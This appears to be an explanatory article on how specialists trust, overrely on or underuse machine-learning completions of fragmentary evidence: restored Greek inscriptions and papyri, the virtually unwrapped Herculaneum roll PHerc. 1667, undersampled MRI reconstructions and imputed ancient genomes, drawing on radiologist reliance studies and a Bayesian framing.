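# Expert trust and overreliance when AI restores fragmentary evidence

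## What is missing, and how people and machines fill it in

Inscriptions, papyri, medical scans and genomes often reach specialists with parts missing. A stone may have lost a corner, fire may have turned a book roll to charcoal, a scanner may have taken only some of its measurements, or too few fragments of old DNA may survive to cover the genome. Specialists fill some of these gaps by inference, and over the past decade they have increasingly done so with machine-learning models, which learn statistical patterns from large collections of examples. Any part of a record that a person or a model has filled in is a *completion*. A wrong completion usually looks no different from a right one, so experts have to decide how much to trust it, and they sometimes trust it too much or too little.

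### Four incomplete objects

The decree IG II² 116, from the Acropolis of Athens, records an alliance between the Athenians and the Thessalian federation around 360 BC. It is missing 378 letters. Epigraphers, who study inscriptions, call each gap a *lacuna*, a place where the writing surface or the ink is gone. Text proposed for a lacuna is a *restoration* or *supplement*, and editors print it in square brackets. A *reading* is a letter that the editor reports as physically present, however worn.

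Epigraphers restore missing text by looking for *parallels*, other texts with similar wording or a similar setting. They rely partly on memory and partly on searching digital collections for strings of letters. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) uses a six-letter gap in this decree to illustrate Ithaca, its model for Greek inscriptions. Ithaca ranked "alliance" (συμμαχία) first, above "assembly" (ἐκκλησία) and "proxenia" (προξενία, a formal tie between a state and a foreigner). All three words have eight letters in Greek and end in the same two, so they all fit the gap's length, but the names of the two peoples elsewhere in the decree favor "alliance".

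PHerc. 1667 is a papyrus roll from Herculaneum, carbonized by the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. Attempts to open it by hand destroyed the outer layers and left a core about 8 cm high, out of an original 19 to 24 cm, according to *We read an entire scroll* (2026) by Vesuvius Challenge, an open research effort to read such rolls. In *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues describe scanning the core with X-rays, flattening the wound sheet by computer and using models to bring out the ink. They recovered the lower parts of some twenty-two columns of Greek. The team did not train the models on letters or words. Papyrologists then proposed letters for places where the papyrus has perished. Their transcription puts those letters in square brackets and a dot under each doubtful letter. Signs like these are *provenance marks*, which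 show what someone observed and what someone supplied.

In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the scanner measures signals that describe the image as a sum of spatial frequencies, and a computer converts them into a picture. An examination can easily take more than half an hour, and skipping some of the measurements shortens it. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), which describes a public collection of raw scans, gives the size of a knee scan as 320 by 320 pixels. If a scanner with a single receiving coil takes only a quarter of the samples, it delivers 25,600 measured values for 102,400 pixels. Converting these values directly produces an image of the knee with false patterns laid over it. Infinitely many images agree with the measurements, so the reconstruction method has to pick one.

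Ancient DNA can have even larger gaps. *Coverage* is the average number of times that sequencing reads each position in a genome. At a coverage of 0.05, roughly 95 positions in every hundred have no read. *Imputation* statistically infers the missing genetic variants from the genomes of people in whom those variants were measured. It works because people inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. The programs treat each chromosome as a patchwork of stretches copied from a reference panel of known genomes, as Sousa da Mota, Rubinacci and colleagues (2023) explain in *Imputation of ancient human genomes*. *Evaluating genotype imputation pipeline for ultra-low coverage ancient genomes* reports a test at 0.05 coverage on the genome of a Neolithic individual from Hungary. For common variants at which this person had inherited a different DNA letter from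 each parent, the method was right about 90% of the time.

### Combining the object with expectation

Every one of these completions combines what the object shows with what other cases lead one to expect. Bayes' rule states how the two should combine. In words: the probability of a candidate, given the traces, is proportional to how common that candidate is in similar cases, multiplied by how probable the traces would be if that candidate were the true one. In symbols, with c for a candidate and t for the surviving traces:

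P(c | t) = P(t | c) × P(c) ÷ P(t)

P(c) is the *prior*, the probability a person or model assigns to a candidate before examining this particular object. P(t | c) is the *likelihood*, which measures how well the candidate fits the traces. P(t) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The result, P(c | t), is the *posterior*.

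Suppose another Athenian stone has the same six-letter gap, with less text around it. A short slanting stroke survives at the foot of the first missing letter. It fits the Σ of "alliance" better than the Ε of "assembly" or the Π of "proxenia", whose lower strokes are level or upright, but wear could have left such a mark whichever letter was carved. All the numbers below are invented.

| Candidate | Similar decrees with this word, out of 100 | Chance of the mark if this word stood there | Decrees with the word and the mark | Posterior |
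|---|---|---|---|---|
| assembly | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 38% |
| alliance | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 46% |
| proxenia | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 15% |

The mark makes "alliance" the leading candidate instead of "assembly". But of the 39 decrees that would show such a mark, 18 have "alliance" and 21 have something else, so "alliance" is still more likely wrong than right. An editor who must print one word should print "alliance", but a historian who wants to base an argument on the word would do better to leave the gap open.

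The result also depends heavily on which texts count as similar. Suppose the editor compares the stone only with treaties, where the three words occur in 30, 60 and 10 of every hundred. "Alliance" rises to 75%, although nothing on the stone has changed. If the slanting stroke had been lost too, every candidate would fit equally well and the posterior would equal the prior. The table also leaves out the possibility that the lost word is none of the three. If one decree in ten had some other word there, with a fit of 0.3, "alliance" would fall to 43%. A ranked list can hide this problem, because its percentages may add up to 100% even when the right answer is not on it.

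A confidence figure like 46% is useful only if about 46% of the answers given that figure are right. This match between stated confidence and actual success is called *calibration*. Checking it requires *ground truth*, the answer against which a completion is scored, but for real gaps that answer may itself be conjecture. When Assael and colleagues scored a restoration of all 378 letters missing from IG II² 116, they compared it with a modern edition whose editors had restored those letters themselves. In most of their tests, they hid surviving letters and checked the restorations against those.

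That kind of test suggests that the invented example is plausible. In *Apollo Restore*, McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on about 600 million words of Greek, then hid passages in texts held back from training. They told the model the exact length of each gap and gave every length from 1 to 20 letters equal weight in the scores. Its first proposal was right for 43% of gaps in documentary papyri (receipts, letters, legal records), 25% in inscriptions and 17.5% in literary papyri. These scores are lower than an unweighted average would be, because about 69% of the test gaps had three letters or fewer and short gaps are much easier. Even so, the first guess for a longer gap usually seems more likely to be wrong than right, although this model beat the strongest earlier ones on all three kinds of text.

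One gap in PHerc. 1667 shows that a completion can depend on how another part of the text is read. The text has "we are by nature", preceded by a damaged word or two. The editors suggested either "base" or wording that means "to do as is in our nature". Apollo Restore first returned "diverse". McGovern and colleagues then changed one letter earlier in the sentence to an alternative from the editors' notes, leaving the gap itself unchanged, and the model returned "to do as". After looking at the images of the papyrus, they concluded that this was the most probable text. The traces that go into Bayes' rule are therefore partly judgements too, since the completion changed with the reading of a single letter.

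*Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026) describes a software method by Zottin and colleagues that combines what is visible on the stone with statistics on letter sequences, which sharply cuts the number of candidates an epigrapher must inspect.

In medical imaging the same rule usually appears as a sum, because taking logarithms turns a product into one. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, write the task as finding the image m that makes

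‖d − Am‖² + λΨ(m)

as small as possible. Here d stands for the measurements and A for the known operation by which the scanner turns an image into measurements, so the left-hand term is small when the image fits the data. It plays the part of the likelihood. Ψ(m) grows as the image departs from what scans normally look like, and so plays the part of the prior, while λ sets how much that counts. In older methods experts wrote Ψ by hand, for instance as a preference for images that compress well. Newer methods learn it from example scans.

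*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) divides an image into a part that the measurements can determine reliably and a part that they cannot. In the extreme case, two images that differ only in the second part would produce identical data. The likelihood is then the same for both, as it is for all candidate words when no stroke survives, and whatever appears in that part comes from the prior. If the prior suits the patient badly, the result may be a *hallucination*, which is structure in a model's output that looks real but is not in the object. The Beckman Institute's *Investigating medical imaging hallucinations* (2022) shows a case from this work, in which a model trained only on adult brains added a realistic fold to the scan of a child's brain.

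Better models would help with a mismatch like that, but they cannot remove the problem. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that when measurements allow sufficiently different answers, any method that fits the data and returns a narrow range of images will sometimes add small false details.

The likelihood in genetics comes from the DNA reads. Suppose a single read shows A at a position where people carry either A or G. That nearly rules out two Gs. A person with two As would almost always produce such a read, and a person with one of each would produce it half the time, so the choice between these two depends heavily on the reference panel. Errors rise where the panel fits badly, as with the child's brain. Sousa da Mota and colleagues thinned 42 well-sequenced ancient genomes to a coverage of one and imputed the rest. The error rate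 stayed below 5% for 36 of the genomes, but it was higher for the African ones, probably because the panel represents Africa's genetic diversity poorly.

### What changes when a model does the filling

Editors were combining traces with expectations long before they had models to help them. Speed is the most obvious change, though the gain for experts looks modest so far. Models produce candidate restorations almost at once, but experts still need time to judge them. McGovern and colleagues timed papyrologists and epigraphers on short texts with several gaps. Unaided, the experts took a median of three minutes. With the model, they took an average of 1.3 minutes less per text, but they were faster on only 11 of the 20 texts.

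Fluency is harder to deal with, because a model trained on large amounts of Greek or Latin will mostly propose words that make sense, even when they are not the original words. In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026), experts reviewed restorations that automatic scoring had counted as errors. Where the length of the gap was unknown, they judged 15% to 25% of these acceptable, depending on the model. The paper takes this as a sign that the scoring is too strict, but it also means that an expert who asks only whether a restoration is acceptable will let through a fair number that differ from the original.

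The form of the output also affects how much uncertainty the user can see. Ithaca gives up to twenty candidates with a probability for each, so the user can see when the second is close to the first. An MRI reconstruction is normally one finished image, which is like receiving only "alliance" in the worked example, without the 46% or the other two words. Imputation programs give a probability for each possible genotype, but researchers often keep only the most likely one for later analysis.

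A human editor's prior comes from parallels that the editor can name and a reviewer can look up. Jo Marchant, in *How AI is unlocking ancient texts* (2025), points out that classicists generally specialise in one time and place because no one can keep up with every source that might be relevant to a new text. Models get around this limit, but they rely on training sets that no expert has read in full. Ithaca's has 78,608 inscriptions. Reading Apollo Restore's 600 million words at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take nearly fourteen years. The fastMRI collection includes more than 1.5 million image slices. Ithaca's training texts also contain restorations by earlier editors, so part of what the model treats as normal Greek is scholarly conjecture. Assael and colleagues defend including these restorations, arguing that experts had accepted them as plausible and that Ithaca also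 offers only plausible suggestions.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, the expert's expectation that a model's output will be good enough to use. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on that output. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output when the expert could have known better. *Underreliance* means rejecting a correct output when the expert's own answer is wrong.

Experts' trust in a tool can differ from their reliance on it. A radiologist may doubt a reconstruction method and still work from its images because the scan offers no others. A mistake is not always overreliance. An editor who prints "alliance" for the invented stone and later turns out to be wrong made a reasonable choice on the evidence, provided there was nothing more to find. The editor relied too much on the model if a close parallel for "assembly" was in a standard collection and the editor stopped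 looking once the model's list appeared.

Researchers in all four fields must decide how far a guess may stand in for an observation, but each field has made more progress on some parts of this problem than on others. Editors of Greek texts have had agreed brackets and dots for marking missing and uncertain letters since the early 1930s, while a reconstructed scan normally shows measured and supplied detail in the same shades of grey. Geneticists can remove data from a well-sequenced genome, impute it and count the errors at each position. Epigraphers can run a similar test on letters that survive, but for the letters actually lost from IG II² 116, they can only compare a restoration with another scholar's.

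## Trust, reliance and overreliance among specialists

A person's opinion of a model is a weak guide to how they will use its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants received AI advice together with explanations and the underlying evidence. Participants who rated themselves more willing to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the evidence more tended to give lower ratings.

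Trust and reliance can differ for good reasons. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but may still follow the advice because it is the best on offer. A client might also trust an adviser in general but reject one recommendation. To find out whether people accept too much AI advice, researchers therefore have to observe what they do, case by case. Few studies have observed specialists this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI at the right moments, and 20 of them used lay people or online workers. Most of the evidence about specialists comes from medicine, especially radiology.

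### When a wrong acceptance is reasonable

Even a careful expert will sometimes accept a wrong answer from a good model. This counts as overreliance only if something gave the error away. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random errors, which have none. If all of a model's errors are random, the best policy is to follow the model whenever it is right more often than the expert, and any wrong answers the expert accepts are bad luck. But if a restoration model kept proposing Athenian formulas for stones from other cities, an epigrapher could notice the pattern, and continuing to accept those proposals would be overreliance.

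Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define this standard exactly in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine a rational decision-maker who has the same case, model output and first opinion as the real person and weighs them by Bayes' rule. They consider only cases where the model and the person's first opinion differ. A person overrelies by adopting the model's answer in more of these cases than the rational decision-maker would. They also measure errors by the resulting loss, which is small when a person gives up an answer that was about as likely to be right as the model's, and much larger when the person's own answer was clearly more likely to be right.

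### Automation bias and anchoring

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes overreliance as usually unintentional. One proposed cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Anchoring* is the influence of a starting point on later judgement, whether that starting point came from a machine, a colleague or the person's own first guess.

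Automation bias and anchoring can produce the same mistake. An epigrapher who sees "alliance" at the top of a model's list before studying the gap, and then publishes that reading, may have deferred to the model or stuck to the first word they saw. The order of work can separate the two. If the epigrapher writes down "assembly" before opening the list, anchoring favors keeping "assembly", while automation bias favors switching to "alliance". Researchers can also present the same suggestion to some people as a model's and to others as a colleague's. Automation bias should make the suggestion more persuasive when it is labeled as a model's, whereas anchoring should have the same effect under either label.

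### Two measures and a hundred cases

To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues record a person's first answer, then show the model's answer, then record the final one. This gives two shares:

switch rate = cases in which the expert switched to the model's right answer ÷ all cases in which the expert was first wrong and the model was right

hold rate = cases in which the expert kept a right answer ÷ all cases in which the expert was first right and the model was wrong

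The researchers call the switch rate relative AI reliance and the hold rate relative self-reliance. A low switch rate points to underreliance and a low hold rate to overreliance. In their experiment, 199 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. With plain advice, the switch rate was about 30% and the hold rate 72%, so participants mostly rejected help they needed. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model raised the switch rate to 39% and left the hold rate almost unchanged.

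Accuracy alone can hide overreliance. In a hypothetical example, an expert working alone gets 60 of 100 cases right, and the model gets 80.

| Expert's first answer | Model's answer | Cases | Right at the end | What the expert did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 50 | 50 | kept the shared answer |
| wrong | right | 30 | 24 | switched in 24 (switch rate 80%) |
| right | wrong | 10 | 2 | held firm in 2 (hold rate 20%) |
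| wrong | wrong | 10 | 0 | ended with a wrong answer |
| Total | | 100 | 76 | |

The expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but the expert also gives up a right answer in eight of the ten cases where only the model is wrong. This is severe overreliance if the scans or stones in those ten cases contain the evidence to reject the model's answer. If they don't, the expert should rely on the model even more. The model is right in 30 of the 40 disputed cases, so an expert who can't tell which 30 would do best to accept its answer in all 40, which would raise accuracy to 80%.

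The framework of Guo and colleagues shows where the loss arises. If the evidence were good enough to settle every disputed case, a perfect judge would adopt the model's answer in 30 of the 40 disputed cases and finish with 90 right answers. The expert in the table adopted it 32 times, which is nearly the right number, but often in the wrong cases. The best use of 32 acceptances would have given 88 right answers. Of the 14 answers the expert lost relative to the perfect judge, two are therefore due to accepting too often and 12 to failing to tell good output from bad. Telling this expert to trust the model less would do little good. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues more generally that researchers often conflate reliance with decision quality.

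The gain also depends on the material. Suppose the expert still gets 60 of 100 cases right at first and both rates stay the same, but the model gets only 40 right (30 that the expert also got right and 10 that the expert got wrong). The expert now ends with 44 right, fewer than the 60 they got alone. The same habits that helped on familiar cases lower accuracy on cases that the model's training data represent poorly.

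*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved people's performance overall but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

### Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

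| Experience | Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists were less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Accuracy was 37 percentage points lower among the most experienced, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, and 60 points lower among the least experienced. The least experienced also followed false suggestions more often than the others did when the suggested category was more alarming than the true one.

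These figures do not give a hold rate, because the radiologists never assessed the same mammograms without a suggestion, and some of the errors would have happened anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, has a similar problem. It counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including answers that a trainee might have given alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying Dratsch's numbers directly to clinics, because the system was simulated. Accuracy may well fall less with a real product, but a difference this large at every level of experience is hard to explain without a good deal of deference to the AI.

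### Radiologists who gave a model too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used more radiologists and a real model and found almost the opposite. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between encounters so that they would not anchor on a remembered prediction. The gap seems to have worked, because their estimates moved towards the AI's figure when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session. The study measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists, so the ground truth was expert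 judgement, much as it is for restored letters.

The AI came closer to that standard than 78% of the radiologists did. Showing the radiologists its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, while showing them the clinical history did improve their accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

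Agarwal and colleagues explain this by estimating how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. In terms of odds (the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent), Bayes' rule multiplies the radiologist's own odds by a factor for the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues let each part carry a power, where a power of 1 means full weight:

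final odds = (own odds)^d × (AI factor)^b

Their best-fitting model has d = 0.88 and b = 0.26. If a radiologist thinks an abnormality is as likely as not, and the AI's prediction is eight times as common in patients who have it as in those who do not, giving the prediction full weight would raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. At the estimated weight, the odds rise only to 8^0.26, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting *automation neglect*.

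Radiologists also made a mistake in the other direction by counting some evidence twice. They and the AI look at the same X-ray, so their own opinion already reflects part of what the AI has detected. In the best-fitting model, radiologists make no allowance for this overlap. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although correct updating would have lowered them. Epigraphers face a similar overlap. A model trained on printed editions and an editor who learned from the same editions may both propose "alliance", but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges.

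The two experiments measured different things, so their results are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues planted errors and measured accuracy on them, which comes close to a hold rate, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far radiologists shifted their judgments across all of a real model's predictions. One expert can make both kinds of error, as in the table of 100 cases, where the expert rejected six correct AI answers and abandoned eight correct answers of their own. Dratsch's radiologists also saw a single category, while Agarwal's saw probabilities. Agarwal's evidence is stronger on the overall effect of a working tool, but Dratsch's is more relevant to output that is wrong and shows no sign of doubt, which is what a faulty completion usually looks like.

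Doctors have underused language models as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

### Whether experience protects

Some newer studies include the comparison that Dratsch's lacked. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine participants examine 20 MRI scans of brain arteries, once with AI marks and once without. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm. Inexperienced participants rated these cases unremarkable in 19 of 30 assessments without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced participants went from 18 to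 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. Long experience seems to have protected against the AI's errors here, but each group was tiny.

In chest radiography, however, even experts followed wrong advice after researchers had told them the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. The 2026 paper by Agarwal and colleagues cites a further analysis of their own data, in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from AI, though radiologists with a better sense of their own accuracy did gain more. On balance, experience seems to help people resist a planted error, but it poorly predicts whether they will gain from a model overall.

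Wrong output can also change where specialists look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly marked a mammogram as clear. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees who changed only their confidence after seeing AI output mostly explained that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, so they had become more confident without necessarily finding anything new in the image.

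Distrusting an AI's answer does not guarantee protection against its errors either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians tended to give neutral or negative ratings to biased answers from a language model. Yet their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after they saw these answers, and revealing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The study was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, since the odds ratio could lie anywhere from about 6 to more than 5,800.

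### A trial in which AI support worked

These findings don't show that AI support makes specialists worse overall. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists usually examine every mammogram. In the AI group, the system decided whether one or two would examine it and highlighted suspicious areas for them. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both. AI also reduced the radiologists' screening work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

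The trial did not measure hold rates, and like the expert in the table, its radiologists could have done better overall while deferring to some errors. But its results limit how much harm such errors could have done. Cancers missed because of a false all-clear would tend to appear later as interval cancers, diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance. The errors were presumably rarer than Dratsch's 12 in 40, and the procedure still sent some mammograms to a second radiologist.

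### Advice and completions

In nearly all of these studies, the model gave advice that the specialist could compare with the scan or the case notes. A completion, by contrast, can replace the evidence that would have exposed its errors. This may increase overreliance because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify.

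MRI reconstruction is the clearest case. Radiologists cannot read the scanner's raw measurements, so the reconstructed image is the first thing they see. Because they have no earlier answer to keep or change, neither the switch rate nor the hold rate can be calculated. If the reconstruction has smoothed away a small lesion, a radiologist can describe the image accurately and still be wrong about the patient. Checking the reading requires evidence from outside the image, such as a scan with more measurements. The reader studies of reconstructed scans discussed later make this kind of comparison.

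Papyrologists reading a sealed papyrus likewise work from an image in which models have brought out the ink. The models used on PHerc. 1667 were not trained on letters or words, so they are unlikely to have produced a long run of sensible Greek on their own. This check is strong for whole sentences but weak for a single damaged letter, because papyrologists can fill in the letter they expect when the image is unclear.

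A restoration model for inscriptions gives output closer to advice. An epigrapher can measure the gap, look for parallels and write down a word before seeing the model's suggestions, so studies of historians using such models can also record what they do without them. The evidence may be thin because the letters are gone, but the model has not altered what remains. Once a restored word such as "alliance" is printed, however, a later historian who searches a database that ignores the brackets around restorations finds it in the text with nothing to compare it against.

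Geneticists have no first opinion to record, because nobody judges millions of missing variants one by one. They choose a program, a reference panel and a minimum probability, then accept or reject the results in bulk. They can compare a few imputed variants with the surviving DNA reads, but at a coverage of 0.05 most positions have none. Their main safeguard is to remove data from a well-sequenced genome and test how well the program restores it, which works only if that genome resembles the one under study. Tests on genomes that the reference panel represents well would not have revealed the higher error rates in ancient African genomes.

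## Reading ink in sealed papyrus scrolls

*The Papyrologist: Artificer of Fact* (1963) and *Text and Context in Transcribing Papyri* (1966), two essays by Herbert Youtie, describe how papyrologists make out damaged letters. Youtie edited Greek papyri at the University of Michigan. In his account, a few clear letters suggest a word, the word suggests what the doubtful strokes ought to be, and the strokes then seem to confirm the word. Nobody could read worn or hurried handwriting without doing this, but it means that editors' expectations influence which letters they see.

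In an invented example, the middle letter of φυ?ιν has lost everything except the curve on its left. Scribes of the period wrote sigma like a C and epsilon like a C with a bar across it, so the curve fits both φύϲιν, "nature", and φύειν, "to produce". An editor halfway through a treatise on human nature will probably see a sigma. Editors print a dot under such a letter, which Youtie treated as a record of doubt. Other scholars who see the dot know that the editor relied partly on context and that they might read the letter differently.

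A dot under a letter marks a doubtful reading of surviving ink, which anyone can dispute by looking at the same spot. When an editor restores a word where no ink survives, others can challenge it only on grammar, parallels and the size of the gap. A single word can contain both. In column 9 of PHerc. 1667, the editors print ἀνθρ̣[ωπ, the beginning of the Greek for "human being". They read four letters, the last of them doubtful, and supplied two more where the papyrus has perished.

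A sealed roll complicates this distinction because no one can look at the ink itself. *Scholarly Editing and AI* calls such texts "true-born virtual" because nobody can open the object to verify the result. The readings of PHerc. 1667 can be no more reliable than the steps that produced the image.

### From the X-ray scan to a flat page

Three attempts to open PHerc. 1667 by hand reduced its diameter from 4.9 cm to 2 cm and its weight from 14 g to about 6 g. According to the University of Kentucky, specialists then gave it a readability score of zero.

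Angelotti and colleagues built a nylon case to fit what was left of the scroll and scanned the scroll at the European Synchrotron in Grenoble, where a particle accelerator produces a very intense X-ray beam. The scan is a block of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each 2.4 micrometres across. CT scans work best on materials that absorb X-rays differently, like bone and muscle, but the ink and the papyrus are both mostly carbon, so the ink barely stands out. It may still leave subtler signs in the texture and shape of the surface, according to Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026). Where the layers are tightly packed, the fibres scatter the beam and blur the scan in ways that software may not be able to correct.

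The scan does not show which voxels belong to the same sheet. A neural network marks the voxels that probably lie on the written side of the papyrus, and software grows a mesh of small four-sided cells along them. Human annotators then check the mesh against the scan and correct it where it has strayed. The network could not do this alone. On validation data, its surface matched the hand-made one with a Dice score of only 0.31. The Dice score is twice the overlap of two areas divided by their sum, so 1 is a perfect match. The low score exaggerates the error, because the sheet is so thin that a slight shift lowers the score sharply, and the hand-made surfaces were approximate too. The roll had 31 turns, or wraps, and annotators spent about 25 hours on each, nearly 800 hours in all.

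The most dangerous mistake at this stage is a *sheet switch*, in which the mesh jumps from one wrap of the scroll to the next. Every letter on the flattened page would still be real, but a line could begin in one column and end in another. In a well-preserved text the Greek would stop making sense, but in a badly broken one a papyrologist might not notice the error.

The software then flattens the mesh with as little stretching as possible and samples the scan at 65 depths through the surface, which gives a slab about 0.15 mm thick. It records where each point on the flat page lies in the original scan, so a papyrologist who doubts a letter can check whether the mesh lies on the right layer.

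The team trained a model to find the ink, using three fragments from rolls that earlier generations had opened by force. Ink on an exposed fragment shows up clearly in infrared photographs. The researchers aligned each photograph with an X-ray scan of the same fragment, and the model learned which patterns in the scan go with ink in the photograph. It then picked up faint traces in PHerc. 1667 before training on any part of that roll. This is good evidence that the writing is real, because the model had learned from photographs of other papyri, not from anyone's idea of what this one contains.

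### A window smaller than a letter

The ink model never processes a whole letter at once. It estimates where there is ink in a square about 0.61 mm wide, then moves on to the next, overlapping square. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) imaged single letters on opened papyri in square regions about 1.5 mm wide, so the model's square covers roughly a sixth of the area of such a region.

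The small window and training that included no letters or words keep the model from relying on expectations about language. If it saw several letters at once, it could learn which sequences are common and sharpen a faint stroke to match, much as Youtie's editor does. Because it sees only a sixth of a letter, it has little to go on except texture. Angelotti and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that this made it "practically impossible" for the model to invent whole letters from a knowledge of words. In a later revision, they describe the window and the training on fragments more cautiously, as safeguards.

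The model can still get a stroke wrong. The fibres on the written side of papyrus run horizontally, and several Greek letters differ only by a horizontal bar. If the model mistakes a fibre for ink, a sigma can become an epsilon and an omicron a theta. It could turn φύϲιν into φύειν this way without any information about Greek words. If it misses a faint bar, the reverse can happen. The window is also wide enough to show how strokes usually run, so the model may learn to fill small gaps in them.

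Expectation also affects the last step, when papyrologists read the ink image in the way Youtie described. It is better for expectation to have an influence here, because an editor can mark a doubtful letter with a dot.

The model probably mistakes strokes more often in some rolls than in others. In the surface study, the researchers trained models to find ink from the surface shape of opened papyrus alone. Models trained on letters from three papyri did well on other letters from the same papyri, with a median Dice score of 0.89. When the researchers left one papyrus out of training and tested on it, the scores were 0.82 and 0.76 for two of the papyri but only 0.48 for the third. Scores also fell to about 0.5 when the researchers coarsened the images to pixels of 2 µm or more, close to the 2.4 µm of the roll scans. The model for PHerc. 1667 uses more than surface shape, so these figures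 do not measure its accuracy, but they suggest that success on one papyrus may not carry over to the next.

### Retraining the model on its own output

The fragments alone did not make the text readable, so the team improved the model over repeated rounds. They ran it over the roll, selected regions where it seemed to show ink, turned its predictions there into new training labels, and retrained it. Researchers call these *pseudo-labels* because they come from a model instead of a photograph. In a test on one column, the labelled training squares increased from 3,396 in the first round to 33,061 in the fifth. For the full reading, the team labelled three of the roll's 22 columns over five rounds.

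The loop may amplify a mistake. If the model mistakes a certain kind of fibre for ink and nobody removes the error, the next version learns to mark such fibres as ink more firmly and in more places. The image would look cleaner after every round, whether the model was learning to detect ink or repeating an error.

The main protection is that a person checks the labels between rounds and keeps only convincing traces. But this check also gives that person's expectations another way to affect the labels. The University of Kentucky describes the papyrologists as essential to creating the models as well as interpreting the text. Someone who knows Greek letters may be more likely to keep a faint trace that completes an epsilon than one that crosses an empty margin. The model's window is too small for it to learn the epsilon from such labels, but it could learn to accept weaker traces as ink.

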